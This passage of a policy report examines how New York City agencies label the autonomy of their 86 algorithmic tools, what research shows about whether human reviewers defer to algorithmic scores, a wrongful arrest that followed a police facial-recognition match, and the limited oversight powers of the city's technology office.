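The laboratory could reasonably have reported all 13 as one sequencing system. The list would then have 74 tools, 11 of them supervised. The supervised share would fall from 27 to 15 percent and the fully autonomous share would rise from 14 to 16 percent, with no change in the city's use of AI. The Mayor's Office did combine its entries, reporting ChatGPT once for four separate offices.

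Weighting each tool by how often an agency uses it would be better than counting tools, but the list doesn't give enough information to do that. Some agencies gave a number, while others wrote "regularly", "occasionally" or "continuous". Nine entries give no frequency, and seven of those are among the ten tools from the police, fire, investigation and medical examiner's offices. None of the three agencies with facial recognition reported how often they run a search.

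Even good figures on how often each tool is used would not show how much its decisions matter. A thousand captions with small errors may matter less than one mistaken match in a criminal case. The most useful total would be the number of decisions of each type that took effect without a person's approval, but the list does not give enough information to calculate it.

### Do similar tools get the same label?

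NYC Public Schools has two AI assistants that answer questions from teachers and pupils. The same division runs both, has used them since May 2023, and describes their purpose in identical words, but it labels the Algebra Teaching Assistant fully autonomous and the general assistant supervised. The division doesn't describe an employee approving the answers of either, though one would expect staff to give the general assistant less freedom because it answers a much broader range of questions.

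The right level is hard to assign partly because it depends on who is asking. When a teacher asks for help with a lesson, the assistant is informative because an employee reads the answer and decides whether to use it. The health department's HELIX, which generates text for the department's own staff, is sensibly labelled informative for the same reason. When a pupil asks, the answer goes straight to a member of the public. A tool that serves both teachers and pupils therefore needs two labels, but OTI's form allows only one.

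Ten tools on the list produce captions or transcripts. Agencies labelled five of them fully autonomous, three monitored and two informative. Some of the difference in labels is justified, as these five examples show.

| Tool and office | What happens before the public gets the text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, Campaign Finance Board | The captions appear live. | Fully autonomous |
| Adobe Premiere Pro, Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment | An editor uses the software to caption a video before broadcast. | Monitored |
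| Adobe Premiere Pro, youth department | Staff edit the video and export it with subtitles. | Informative |
| Microsoft Teams, Mayor's Office to End Domestic and Gender-Based Violence | Staff check the transcript for accuracy and then email it. | Monitored |
| GoTranscript, Deputy Mayor for Communications | Staff read the draft twice more, correct it and send it for publication. | Informative |

Live captions appear too quickly for anyone to check them first, so they belong at the top of the autonomy scale. The two offices that use Premiere Pro gave it different labels, which is harder to justify because it does much the same job in both. The two offices that check transcripts also chose different levels, though they follow almost the same procedure. "Monitored" looks wrong for the Teams transcripts in particular, because nobody receives them until an employee sends them.

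The clearest inconsistency involves cameras. Four tools interpret video and pass the result to staff, and they have all four labels between them:

- The Fire Department's cameras look for smoke and brush fires. Staff who receive an alert view the camera and decide whether to respond. The label is informative.
- The Department of Environmental Protection's roadside cameras listen for loud mufflers and try to read the licence plate. Staff review the recordings to help decide whether to issue a summons. The label is supervised.
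- OTI's Fusus system emails an alert to monitoring staff when, for example, a person enters a restricted area. The label is monitored.
- FloodVision estimates the depth of flooding from traffic cameras. The Department of Environmental Protection uses its estimates as one of several sources for identifying places that flood. The label is fully autonomous.

By OTI's definitions, FloodVision should probably be classed as informative, since it only supplies evidence that staff can weigh or ignore. The department may have called it fully autonomous because nobody has to operate it. That reading of autonomy would also explain why the laboratory labelled its sequencing programs supervised, if a scientist has to start each run.

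So some agencies may be reporting whether the software can run without an employee, and others whether its output can take effect without one. OTI's definitions are about the second. A camera that runs all night and sends its findings to an engineer is automatic only in the first sense.

Other labels may understate a tool's autonomy. The health department labels ChoiceMaker as supervised. The tool looks for duplicate records in the city's immunisation and lead registries, and its output feeds both manual and automated merging. If the automated merging happens without a person's approval, the tool is more autonomous than its label suggests, and an error could put one child's vaccinations on another child's record.

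The translator for text messages to 311 has a similar problem. It translates a resident's message into English for the 311 agent, then translates the agent's reply into the resident's language. OTI labels the tool informative, which is fair for the incoming message. But an agent who needed the translator to read the question probably can't check the translated answer. For the reply, the tool works much like Google Translate, which OTI labels fully autonomous. A third translation tool, a handheld device that the Department of Correction tried out six times in 2025, is supervised.

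Correcting labels like these would change which tools are labeled fully autonomous more than it would change the total. Moving FloodVision down and the general school assistant up would keep the total at 12, and adding the 311 translator would raise it to 13.

### What the labels are good for

Agencies choose each tool's label themselves from four options on a form. The form has no field for a reason or for how often employees departed from the tool's output. OTI gives agencies guidance and prepares their material for publication, but it does not say that it checks the labels against what staff do. City & State noted that the state auditors also pointed out that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools.

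Even the editing seems to have been light. The Copilot entry is duplicated, and the list of questions in the appendix refers agencies to "XXXX" for the full definitions of the autonomy levels. The definitions appear a few pages later, but an official who missed them would have had to guess what the levels meant.

The labels are still useful because they put agencies on record about how they use each tool, in enough detail for an outsider to notice when a label doesn't match the tool's description. Agencies have little reason to exaggerate a tool's independence, so "fully autonomous" is fairly believable when the description supports it. An agency can overstate autonomy by misunderstanding the question, as happened with FloodVision, but that tool's description makes the mistake easy to spot.

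A label of lower autonomy deserves more caution because it describes what employees do as well as what the software does. NYC Public Schools gives the label "supervised" to two tools that calculate teachers' annual ratings. One uses a statistical model of pupils' test scores, and the other averages evaluators' marks from lesson observations. State law makes the ratings a significant factor in personnel decisions, and they can help determine whether a teacher gets tenure. The entries explain the calculations in some detail but don't identify, even by role, the person whose permission a supervised tool requires, though there may well be one.

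OTI could fix part of this problem by asking agencies what happens to a tool's output if no employee responds. OTI could then distinguish FloodVision from a tool that acts alone, and agencies would find the question easier to answer consistently than a choice between four abstract levels. OTI would still not learn what employees do when they respond.

When someone on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, wins money in an injury lawsuit, the program can reclaim what it spent on treating that injury. The Department of Social Services uses a tool that marks each of the person's past treatments as related or unrelated to the injury. The department labels the tool informative because an employee reviews the results before the department notifies the person. But if reviewers approve nearly all the marks without looking closely, the software in practice determines how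 much the person owes. The department doesn't report in its entry how many marks reviewers change, and OTI's form has no place for this number.

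## Whether human review keeps the decision with a person

New York agencies label 63 of their 86 tools informative or supervised, meaning an employee has to act before the tool's output affects anyone. A tool gets the same label whether the employee weighs each case carefully or approves whatever appears on the screen. These responses differ in deference, the extent to which people follow a tool's output because they have seen it.

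A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are deferring to the software. If the Department of Social Services' reviewers accepted 98 percent of the software's marks on injured people's Medicaid treatments, they might be approving the marks without checking them, or the software might be right 98 percent of the time. To tell which, the department would have to know what the reviewers would have decided without the software.

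### Two ways to measure deference

Suppose a benefits office uses a program that recommends granting or refusing emergency payments. For a month, the office records every recommendation but shows it to staff in only a random half of cases. Staff agree with the program in 92 percent of the cases where they see its recommendation and in 70 percent of those where they don't. The difference of 22 percentage points measures how much they defer to the program.

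This effect is larger than it looks, because staff would have disagreed with the program in only 30 percent of cases on their own. Seeing the recommendation removed almost three-quarters of that disagreement. The office has to choose the cases at random, because staff who could decide when to see the recommendation would probably do so in the hard cases. It also needs enough cases for a reliable estimate. With 200 in each half, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

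A reviewer's deference to the program can help or hurt residents, depending on whether the program is right. Suppose the office later works out the correct answer for every case and finds that the program was right in 80% of them.

| In every 100 cases | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Staff agree with a correct recommendation (out of 80) | 64 | 78 |
| Staff agree with a wrong recommendation (out of 20) | 6 | 14 |
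| Total agreement | 70 | 92 |
| Correct decisions by staff | 78 | 84 |

Staff who see the program's recommendation get 84 of 100 cases right, compared with 78 when they decide without it and 80 for the program alone, so the office has good reason to keep the program. But staff who see the recommendation correct only 6 of the program's 20 errors, and they would have decided 14 of those cases correctly without it. A person whom the program wrongly refuses therefore gets much less protection from human review than the overall accuracy suggests.

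For tools that produce a number, researchers often use another measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A case manager first rates a resident's need at 40 out of 100. The tool then shows 80, and she settles on 70. She has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the tool's number, so the weight she gave it is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, a weight of 1 means she adopted its number, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

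The formula divides by the difference between her first rating and the tool's, so it fails when the two match and gives erratic results when they are close. The experiment also requires her to commit to a rating before she sees the score. After writing down 40, she may be reluctant to change it, so the experiment could understate how much reviewers defer to the tool in an office where the score appears first.

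OTI's form asks agencies for neither measure. The evidence on how officials treat algorithmic advice comes mostly from other places.

### Officials who catch bad scores

Some of the best evidence that staff can resist a wrong score comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates a child's risk of later being removed from home. For a time the program miscalculated some of its inputs, so the scores they saw were sometimes too high or too low.

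De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The workers' decisions had moved towards the scores after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

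The workers could check the score against the caller's account, which the program did not use, and against the family's records, which they could look up themselves. For example, a worker who had heard a neighbour complain about an untidy garden had reason to doubt a score as high as 19.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions at the same hotline. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool left out. The effect on accuracy was less clear, and a smaller disparity does not prove that each departure from the algorithm was correct.

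An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, came close to measuring how people's decisions differ when a system's output is shown to them and when it is hidden. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2023) randomised whether a judge received a risk assessment before deciding on an arrested person's release. Across about 1,900 cases, providing the assessment made little overall difference to the decisions.

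In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) returned to the experiment and found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. The decision stayed with a person in Dane County, but it is unclear what the county gained from the tool.

### Officials who follow them

From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases.

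That figure alone doesn't show whether clerks deferred to the system or actually agreed with it. Still, it would be remarkable if a short computerised interview classified more than 99 percent of jobseekers the way an experienced clerk would have.

Automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine's output, leads people to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort matters for office software, where accepting a recommendation may take one click and rejecting it may take a written explanation.

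People may also be bad at telling when to trust a score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts its discussion of human oversight from a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. Those who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone, and participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The participants were online workers, so experienced judges might do better.

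Professional experience does not always stop reviewers from following discriminatory recommendations, however. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's recommendations as a fair one's. Unlike the Allegheny workers, they had no phone call to compare the recommendations with.

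Training in the use of such advice may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with civilians of similar age and education on a simulated task of identifying military targets. Participants in both groups received help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training seemed to make them more likely to use the advice appropriately, but the experiment could not establish that the training was the cause, because cadets also differ from other young people in other ways.

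### Officials who follow them selectively

A reviewer who sometimes overrides a tool may still have bad reasons for choosing when to do so. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for this. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

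In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904 participants, gave the same result, but people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants also showed no special trust in algorithms, and stereotypes did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice.

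Civil servants may still defer too much. The experiments compared two kinds of adviser, and would have given the same result if people deferred too much to both. The third experiment also took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials using a discriminatory risk-scoring system had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect may wear off.

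American judges have followed risk-score recommendations selectively in real cases. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score and recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones.

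So officials' freedom to depart from a score narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County and widened one in Kentucky. In both places the decision remained with people, at least in part, but no autonomy label can show whether they decided well.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the pretrial experiment, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies. His argument has two parts:

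1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, and most of the evidence suggests that they cannot do this reliably.
2. A government can nevertheless point to the human overseer as a safeguard, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool and harder to hold anyone responsible when it fails. The employee takes the blame for errors that she had little chance of catching.

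Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of human oversight works, with experimental evidence if necessary. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it.

The Allegheny findings weaken the first part of the argument, since workers there did catch errors, but they fit Green's remedy quite well. The county could have cited that evidence in favour of its own arrangement, while the Polish job centres would have had trouble producing any. The harder problem for Green is that a city with 86 tools cannot afford to run an experiment on each one. Trials would be worthwhile for tools that affect a family, a home or someone's liberty, but are unnecessary for the staff who check captions.

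The European Union's AI Act instead addresses automation bias by name, and expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines this attempt to remove the bias by law. Awareness is easy to require, but it won't help much if the reviewer has no time to check the output or nothing to compare it with.

### Police facial recognition in New York

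The New York Police Department (NYPD) relies heavily on the argument that people make the decisions. It labels its facial recognition system "informative" because a match is only a lead. The department states in its revised policy from February 2026, *Facial Recognition* (2026), that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result.

The procedure contains a lot of human review. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition Technology*, an entry in its Patrol Guide from March 2020, sets out 16 steps, which come down to these:

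1. A detective sends an image of an unknown person to the Facial Identification Section, a specialist unit.
2. An investigator in that unit checks that the request has a permitted purpose and chooses the image to search with.
3. The software compares it with a collection of arrest and parole photographs and produces a pool of candidates.
4. The investigator compares the faces by eye, then does a background check on any likely candidate.
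5. Other investigators review the candidate, and a supervisor approves or rejects the match.
6. The detective gets a report warning that the match does not amount to probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and has to investigate further.

A false match should therefore have to get past several people, but none of them looks through the whole photograph collection. The software ranks faces by similarity and can offer candidates even when the culprit has never been arrested, so the reviewers may be choosing among innocent lookalikes. In that case, they are supposed to reject every candidate.

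#### The arrest of Trevis Williams

On 10 February 2025, a woman cleaning a building in Manhattan saw a delivery man exposing himself. She told the police that he was about 5 feet 6 inches tall and seemed to weigh about 160 pounds. She had seen him delivering for Amazon in the area before. The police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds, according to The New York Times (2025).

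Williams's photograph was in the collection because the police had arrested him a week earlier on an assault charge, which a court later dismissed. An examiner picked him from the software's candidates and produced a report with the usual warning. Detectives then put his picture in an array of six photos, all of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. The woman chose him, and a detective wrote, "Confident it is him."

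The police took Williams into custody on 21 April and charged him the next day. He told them that he was not the man in the surveillance images and that he had been at his job in Connecticut on the day of the crime. He urged the detective to check his employment records. He spent more than two days in jail. Data from his phone placed him about 12 miles away at the time of the crime, and prosecutors dismissed the case in July. Cranmore (2025) reported in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny* that the arrest had stalled Williams's application to become a correctional officer.

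The Legal Aid Society, the public defenders who represented him, wrote to the department's inspector general that the Facial Identification Section had searched for the suspect and found no match (*Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, 2025). A few hours later, the same detective uploaded a possible match that, according to police records, came from another unit, the Intelligence Division's Special Activities Unit.

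If that account is right, human review worked the first time, because the specialists reviewed the software's results and declined to name anyone. The detective then got a name from a second unit. The Patrol Guide requires intelligence investigators to follow "an analogous procedure", but Legal Aid could not establish whether the second unit had done so, which software it had used or whether it had searched other photographs.

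#### The department's answer

A police spokesman, Brad Weekes, told The New York Times that the woman's identification of the suspect had supplied the evidence for the arrest. He called it "factually inaccurate" to say that the department had made false arrests based on the technology. By the department's reasoning, the software suggested a name, and detectives had probable cause only after a witness independently confirmed it.

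The reasoning requires the witness's identification to be independent of the software's match, but it wasn't. The software had picked Williams because his face resembled the culprit's, and the detectives then asked the witness to judge the same resemblance. She could easily make the same mistake as the software, and a photograph of his face couldn't show her that he was eight inches too tall to be the culprit.

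How a suspect was found affects how much a witness's choice proves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose detectives think their suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the witness would pick a guilty man from the array 60 percent of the time. If a mistaken tip put an innocent man in the array, she might pick him 10 percent of the time. Her choice would then raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 86 percent (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)). If a computer put him there by searching a large collection for the most similar face, she might pick him 40 percent of the time. The same choice, made with the same confidence, would then raise the probability to only 60 percent.

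Police in Detroit and Indiana may not put someone in a line-up based on a facial recognition match until other evidence, such as fingerprints or phone data, connects that person to the crime. New York has no such rule. Its detectives never asked Amazon who delivered to the building, though the company said it would have cooperated.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, also had a policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, but they arrested him in 2024 for a check fraud he did not commit. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, as ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That ruling would not settle a case like Williams's, in which the police could point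 to a witness.

The NYPD's revised policy weakens one part of the review. Under the 2020 procedure, the specialist unit did the background check, comparing what it knew about a candidate with the details of the crime. This check was the obvious point to notice a difference in height. The 2026 policy assigns it to the detective who requested the search, who probably wants a suspect more than the specialists do. The NYPD's public question-and-answer page still describes the check as the specialists' work.

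The police department can also get facial recognition results from people its procedure does not cover. In June 2024 a fire marshal ran a protester's photograph through the Fire Department's own facial recognition software and emailed the results to a police detective. A judge concluded that the Fire Department had done what the police could not do under their own rules. The Fire Department responded that its marshals use the software as one of many tools in fire investigations and work closely with the police.

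No one knows how often the safeguards fail, and the NYPD does not tally their successes and failures. Legal Aid counts seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years, and the American Civil Liberties Union lists more than a dozen across the country. The NYPD runs thousands of searches a year, so the rate would be very low if seven were the true total, but Legal Aid counted only the cases it came across.

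The city's Department of Investigation, which includes the police inspector general, published a report on 17 November 2026. It found that the NYPD largely complies with the city's surveillance law but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

Detectives can ignore a match, as the label "informative" requires. In Williams's case they acted on the match, and almost everything that happened to him afterwards resulted from the software selecting his photograph.

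### What reviewers need

Time is the easiest condition to check. An employee who has to review 60 cases in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, she can do 21 a day and has to accept the software's results for most of the rest. An agency can work this out before it buys the tool. If employees won't have enough time, it could choose a sample of cases for full review and admit that the software decides the others.

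The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the tool. Allegheny's hotline workers had the caller's account. New York's detectives had a physical description and the name of the culprit's apparent employer, but their case shows that such information helps only if someone compares it with the tool's output. One remedy is to require reviewers to form a provisional view before they see the score. The Administration for Children's Services goes further and never shows its reviewers the score.

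Reviewers have the authority to refuse only if their refusals have consequences. Workers at Homebase, the homelessness-prevention program, lose that authority when their overrides run out. The police specialists had plenty of formal authority, but when they found no match, the detective could go to another unit. A supervisor should at least have to approve a second search and explain why the first answer was not good enough.

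Even an employee with all of this may go along with a score she thinks is wrong if refusing could get her into trouble. Suppose she believes there is a 70 percent chance the score is mistaken. Her manager will blame the software if she follows a wrong score, but if she overrides it, she has a 30 percent chance of being wrong and having to answer for it personally. Following the score is safer for her, though the resident would be better off if she didn't. An agency can remove that incentive by asking for the same justification for accepting a score as for rejecting it.

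## What the technology office can require of an agency

Any agency can give its reviewers enough time and ask them to justify accepting a score as well as rejecting one. If an agency is reluctant, someone with authority over it has to require this, and in New York the obvious candidate is the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). OTI can require agencies to report their algorithmic tools once a year, and it can block software from the systems it runs. But it has no working procedure for approving an agency's tool before use, and there is no well-known case of OTI ordering another agency to stop using one.

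### Seven possible powers

| Power | Where OTI gets it | Does it bind an agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a yearly report on tools | Local Law 35 and Executive Order 3 | Yes, but the law sets no penalty |
| Issue guidance on AI | Executive Order 3 | Not as OTI has written it so far |
| Assess a tool's risks | OTI's 2023 AI Action Plan | No, agencies take part voluntarily |
| Approve a tool before use | Nowhere yet, because OTI has not finished the requirements | No |
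| Set terms for contracts | City requirements on privacy and cybersecurity | Only on those two subjects |
| Host the software | OTI runs the systems | Yes, for anything on those systems |
| Control the money | OTI's own budget | Only for OTI's own projects |

Local Law 35 requires each agency to report its algorithmic tools by 31 December every year. Agencies report to the Mayor's Office of Operations or another office the mayor designates, according to the text of the law reprinted in the New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, a 2024 bill to amend it. OTI manages the list under Executive Order 3 rather than Local Law 35 (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, 2026), so a later mayor could give the job to another office without changing the law.

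OTI mostly gets agencies to take part by asking them. According to citymeetings.nyc, an official told the City Council in October 2024 that OTI had "solicited" 24 more offices for the next list, including the council itself and the offices of other elected officials.

OTI's power to issue guidance is less clear. In *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2023), OTI wrote that consolidating the city's technology bodies had given it "new authority to set citywide policies and procedures". Executive Order 3 directs agencies to cooperate with OTI's information technology policies, but it directs OTI only to "guide" agencies on algorithmic tools.

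The order can therefore be read in two ways. If an AI model is treated like any other information technology, OTI could write a rule about it that every agency under the mayor would have to follow. If the clause on algorithmic tools limits the general clause, OTI can only advise. Lawyers usually let a specific provision override a general one, which favours the narrower reading. The mayor could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the order.

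OTI has not tested the broader reading. Its *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025) describes public engagement as a tool that agencies "should consider using", so an agency that considers it and decides against it has still followed the guidance.

OTI uses firmer language when a law supports it. *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Definitions* states that agencies whose AI uses identifying information "must continue to comply" with the city's Identifying Information Law and its citywide privacy policies. So OTI may have more control over a tool because the tool uses residents' data than because it is AI. These rules would mostly not apply to a model that times traffic lights using only vehicle speeds, even if the model worked badly.

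The city already has contracting requirements on privacy and cybersecurity, and OTI planned to add standards for AI that might cover performance, fairness and how well a supplier can explain its product. These terms matter because an agency cannot give OTI a tool's error rates if its contract doesn't give it the right to see them.

Hosting gives OTI its most direct control. The administrator of a Microsoft environment decides which features its users get, so OTI kept Copilot Chat off in the environment it hosts without needing a chatbot policy or evidence of harm. The Department of Environmental Protection, which has its own Microsoft environment, lists Copilot among its tools.

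Turning a product on or off is a crude form of control. OTI can't use it to make a caseworker judge a case before seeing its score. And once staff depend on a tool, switching it off may harm residents more than the flaw OTI wants fixed.

OTI has little control over spending outside its own projects. In the Action Plan, it offered agencies help with "budget development" but claimed no veto over what they spend. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that OTI had mismanaged both the work and the contracts on one of its own projects, MyCity, the city's website for services and benefits. MyCity had cost $100 million by then, and OTI was asking for another $81 million.

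### What happens when an agency refuses

Suppose a housing agency wants a model that reads tenants' complaints and ranks them by urgency. The complaints contain names and addresses, so the privacy rules apply. OTI can refuse to host the model, but if the agency runs it on its own server, OTI can offer to assess the risks and the agency can decline. The model appears on OTI's list the following spring.

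Suppose somebody notices that an agency's model ranks complaints too low when the tenant writes poor English. The city's technology office (OTI) can advise the agency to fix it. If the agency's commissioner refuses, OTI's head can take the dispute to the first deputy mayor, and the mayor can order the commissioner to act. If OTI does not host the tool, it can stop the agency mainly by persuading the mayor. That would not work if the tool belonged to the Comptroller or another separately elected official.

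The MyCity Chatbot ended in roughly the same way, though it was OTI's own tool. According to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable", promised to get rid of it and did. The outlet asked City Hall and OTI whether they had found other inappropriate uses of AI in city agencies, and neither answered.

People who want an agency to stop using AI seem to know that the agency itself has the power to decide. In 2026 parents, teachers and a majority of council members called on the schools chancellor to impose a moratorium on AI tools in the public schools. The school system writes its own guidance on AI. It released a draft early in the year, which met a backlash. It then missed its June deadline for an updated version and had still not released one in late August.

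### From a task force to a technology office

New York's first body for overseeing algorithms was a task force that could only study how agencies used them in decisions affecting residents. The City Council passed the bill creating it on 11 December 2017, and the bill became law the next month without the mayor's signature, according to the clerk's certification on the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 49 of 2018* (2018). Route Fifty's *New York City moves to create accountability for algorithms* (2017) called it the country's first measure of its kind. The council made exceptions for information that would interfere with law enforcement, compromise public safety or reveal proprietary material, including suppliers' secrets.

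The task force finished its work in 2019. That November, Mayor Bill de Blasio issued Executive Order 50, which created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer and called for policies on the ethical use of algorithmic tools. State auditors later found that during the 25 months the order was in effect, the city built a system for reporting tools but wrote no policies on their fair use and set up no way to handle complaints.

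The city chose to leave some tools out of its reporting. Agencies reported 23 tools for 2020, and the city published 16. The city told the auditors that it had left out tools reported by the Department of Probation because they did not need to be disclosed. For 2021, the city asked agencies to report only "high-priority" tools, according to New York City's *2021 algorithmic tools reporting*. These were tools that used AI or machine learning, or that handled personally identifying information.

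The officer's work passed to OTI in January 2022. Local Law 35 had just written the reporting duty into law, but it did not supply the missing rules on use.

### The 2023 state audit

The office of Tom DiNapoli, the state comptroller and New York State's elected auditor, examined a sample of four agencies to see how New York City controlled its use of AI from January 2019 to November 2022. The auditors concluded that the city "does not have an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller: New York City agencies are using AI without guardrails* (2023).

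None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking the purposes and outcomes of its AI tools. The Administration for Children's Services did best and was the only one with detailed records of its tools. It also showed evidence of trying to address bias in them, including in the model that ranks investigations for extra review, though no central rule required it to keep those records or address bias.

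The New York Police Department told the auditors that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, had evaluated its facial recognition software. The auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation or set a minimum accuracy for the software. Without a minimum, no test result could have counted as a failure. A central office with the power to approve tools could have required the department to set one before it first used the software.

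The Department of Education had not reported a tool that makes personalised lesson plans. The Department of Buildings said that it used no AI. But it let private facade inspectors, who check buildings of more than six storeys every five years, use AI to find defects in addition to any hands-on inspection, according to The Forum. The inspectors did not have to tell the department when they used AI, and the department did not think it was responsible for overseeing this.

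OTI exercises almost all of its powers through agencies, which report tools, receive guidance and sign contracts. If an agency decides that a private facade inspector's software is not its responsibility, OTI has nobody to instruct, even though a missed crack could still injure someone on the pavement.

City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration and a different structure, and that the new technology office (OTI) left the city well placed to take a more centralised approach. The point about timing was fair, because OTI existed for only about ten of the 47 months the audit covered. The auditors could check the claim about centralisation when they returned.

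### The Action Plan and its unfinished parts

OTI published its AI Action Plan in October 2023, eight months after the audit. Of the plan's 37 actions, the closest to an approval power was a process for reviewing existing and proposed AI projects. OTI would examine a project's reliability, bias, privacy, security and other risks, and could review the tool again once it was running to see whether it still did what the agency had bought it for.

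Two years later, the *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) from the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) listed 27 of the 37 actions as complete, eight as in progress and two as not begun. Four of the eight in progress would have given OTI more say over what agencies do.

| Action | Commitment in October 2023 | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of AI projects | Begin within 12 months | In progress |
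| Review tools already in operation | Begin within 24 months | In progress |
| Define what OTI and agencies each do on supported projects | Finish within 12 months | In progress |
| Write standards or guidance for AI contracts | Finish within 24 months | In progress, with the commitment reduced to beginning within 24 months |

OTI had promised only to begin the first two, so it was not late with them. It had drafted a risk assessment policy, a review process and a monitoring process, and piloted them with several agency projects. But most of the completed actions, such as setting up a steering committee, holding listening sessions, building a website and publishing definitions, did not require OTI to tell an agency no.

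In the 2023 plan, OTI called AI "an umbrella term without precise boundaries" and included statistical regression and expert systems, which apply rules that people have written. This broad definition suits a survey of what agencies are doing, but it is a poor basis for requiring approval before agencies use AI, because an analyst could not tell whether an ordinary regression needed approval. An approval rule would need a narrower test, perhaps based on how a tool could affect residents.

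OTI also planned to build AI governance into the city's existing processes for reviews, purchasing and risk management. This could matter more than another guidance document. If agencies could not complete a purchase in their purchasing software without a risk assessment, the assessment would be compulsory in practice, whatever the Action Plan called it. This requirement would still miss tools that agencies build themselves or get free.

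### The follow-up audit

On 27 August 2026, DiNapoli's office published a follow-up to its 2023 audit. Smart Cities Dive reported that OTI had "partially implemented" all three of the audit's recommendations: to adopt a unified framework for AI, to identify gaps in policy, and to put in place policies for effective governance.

The auditors credited OTI with defining AI, publishing preliminary guidance on generative AI, convening the steering committee and starting on risk assessment. But as of April 2026, the risk-assessment process was unfinished, and OTI still had to develop requirements for approving AI tools, procedures to ensure good data, ways to monitor accuracy and bias, and a definition of acceptable use.

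Agencies also did not have to submit to OTI's review. According to City & State, OTI carried out some risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis". Voluntary review can improve the tools that agencies bring in, but OTI can't judge from those how safe the rest are, because an agency that worries about its tool is more likely to ask for help than one that has never thought about the risks.

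DiNapoli said that the city had made progress but lacked consistent standards, a complete inventory and a formal process for handling the public's concerns about AI. His office had earlier found no process for complaints under the 2019 order, so three mayors had now left the city without one.

OTI thanked the comptroller and said that it was reviewing the recommendations. It also pointed to the record number of tools it had listed, but this addresses disclosure more than control, because listing a tool does not by itself allow OTI to make an agency change it. In the city's defence, DiNapoli had found in 2025 that New York State had no effective AI governance framework for its own agencies.

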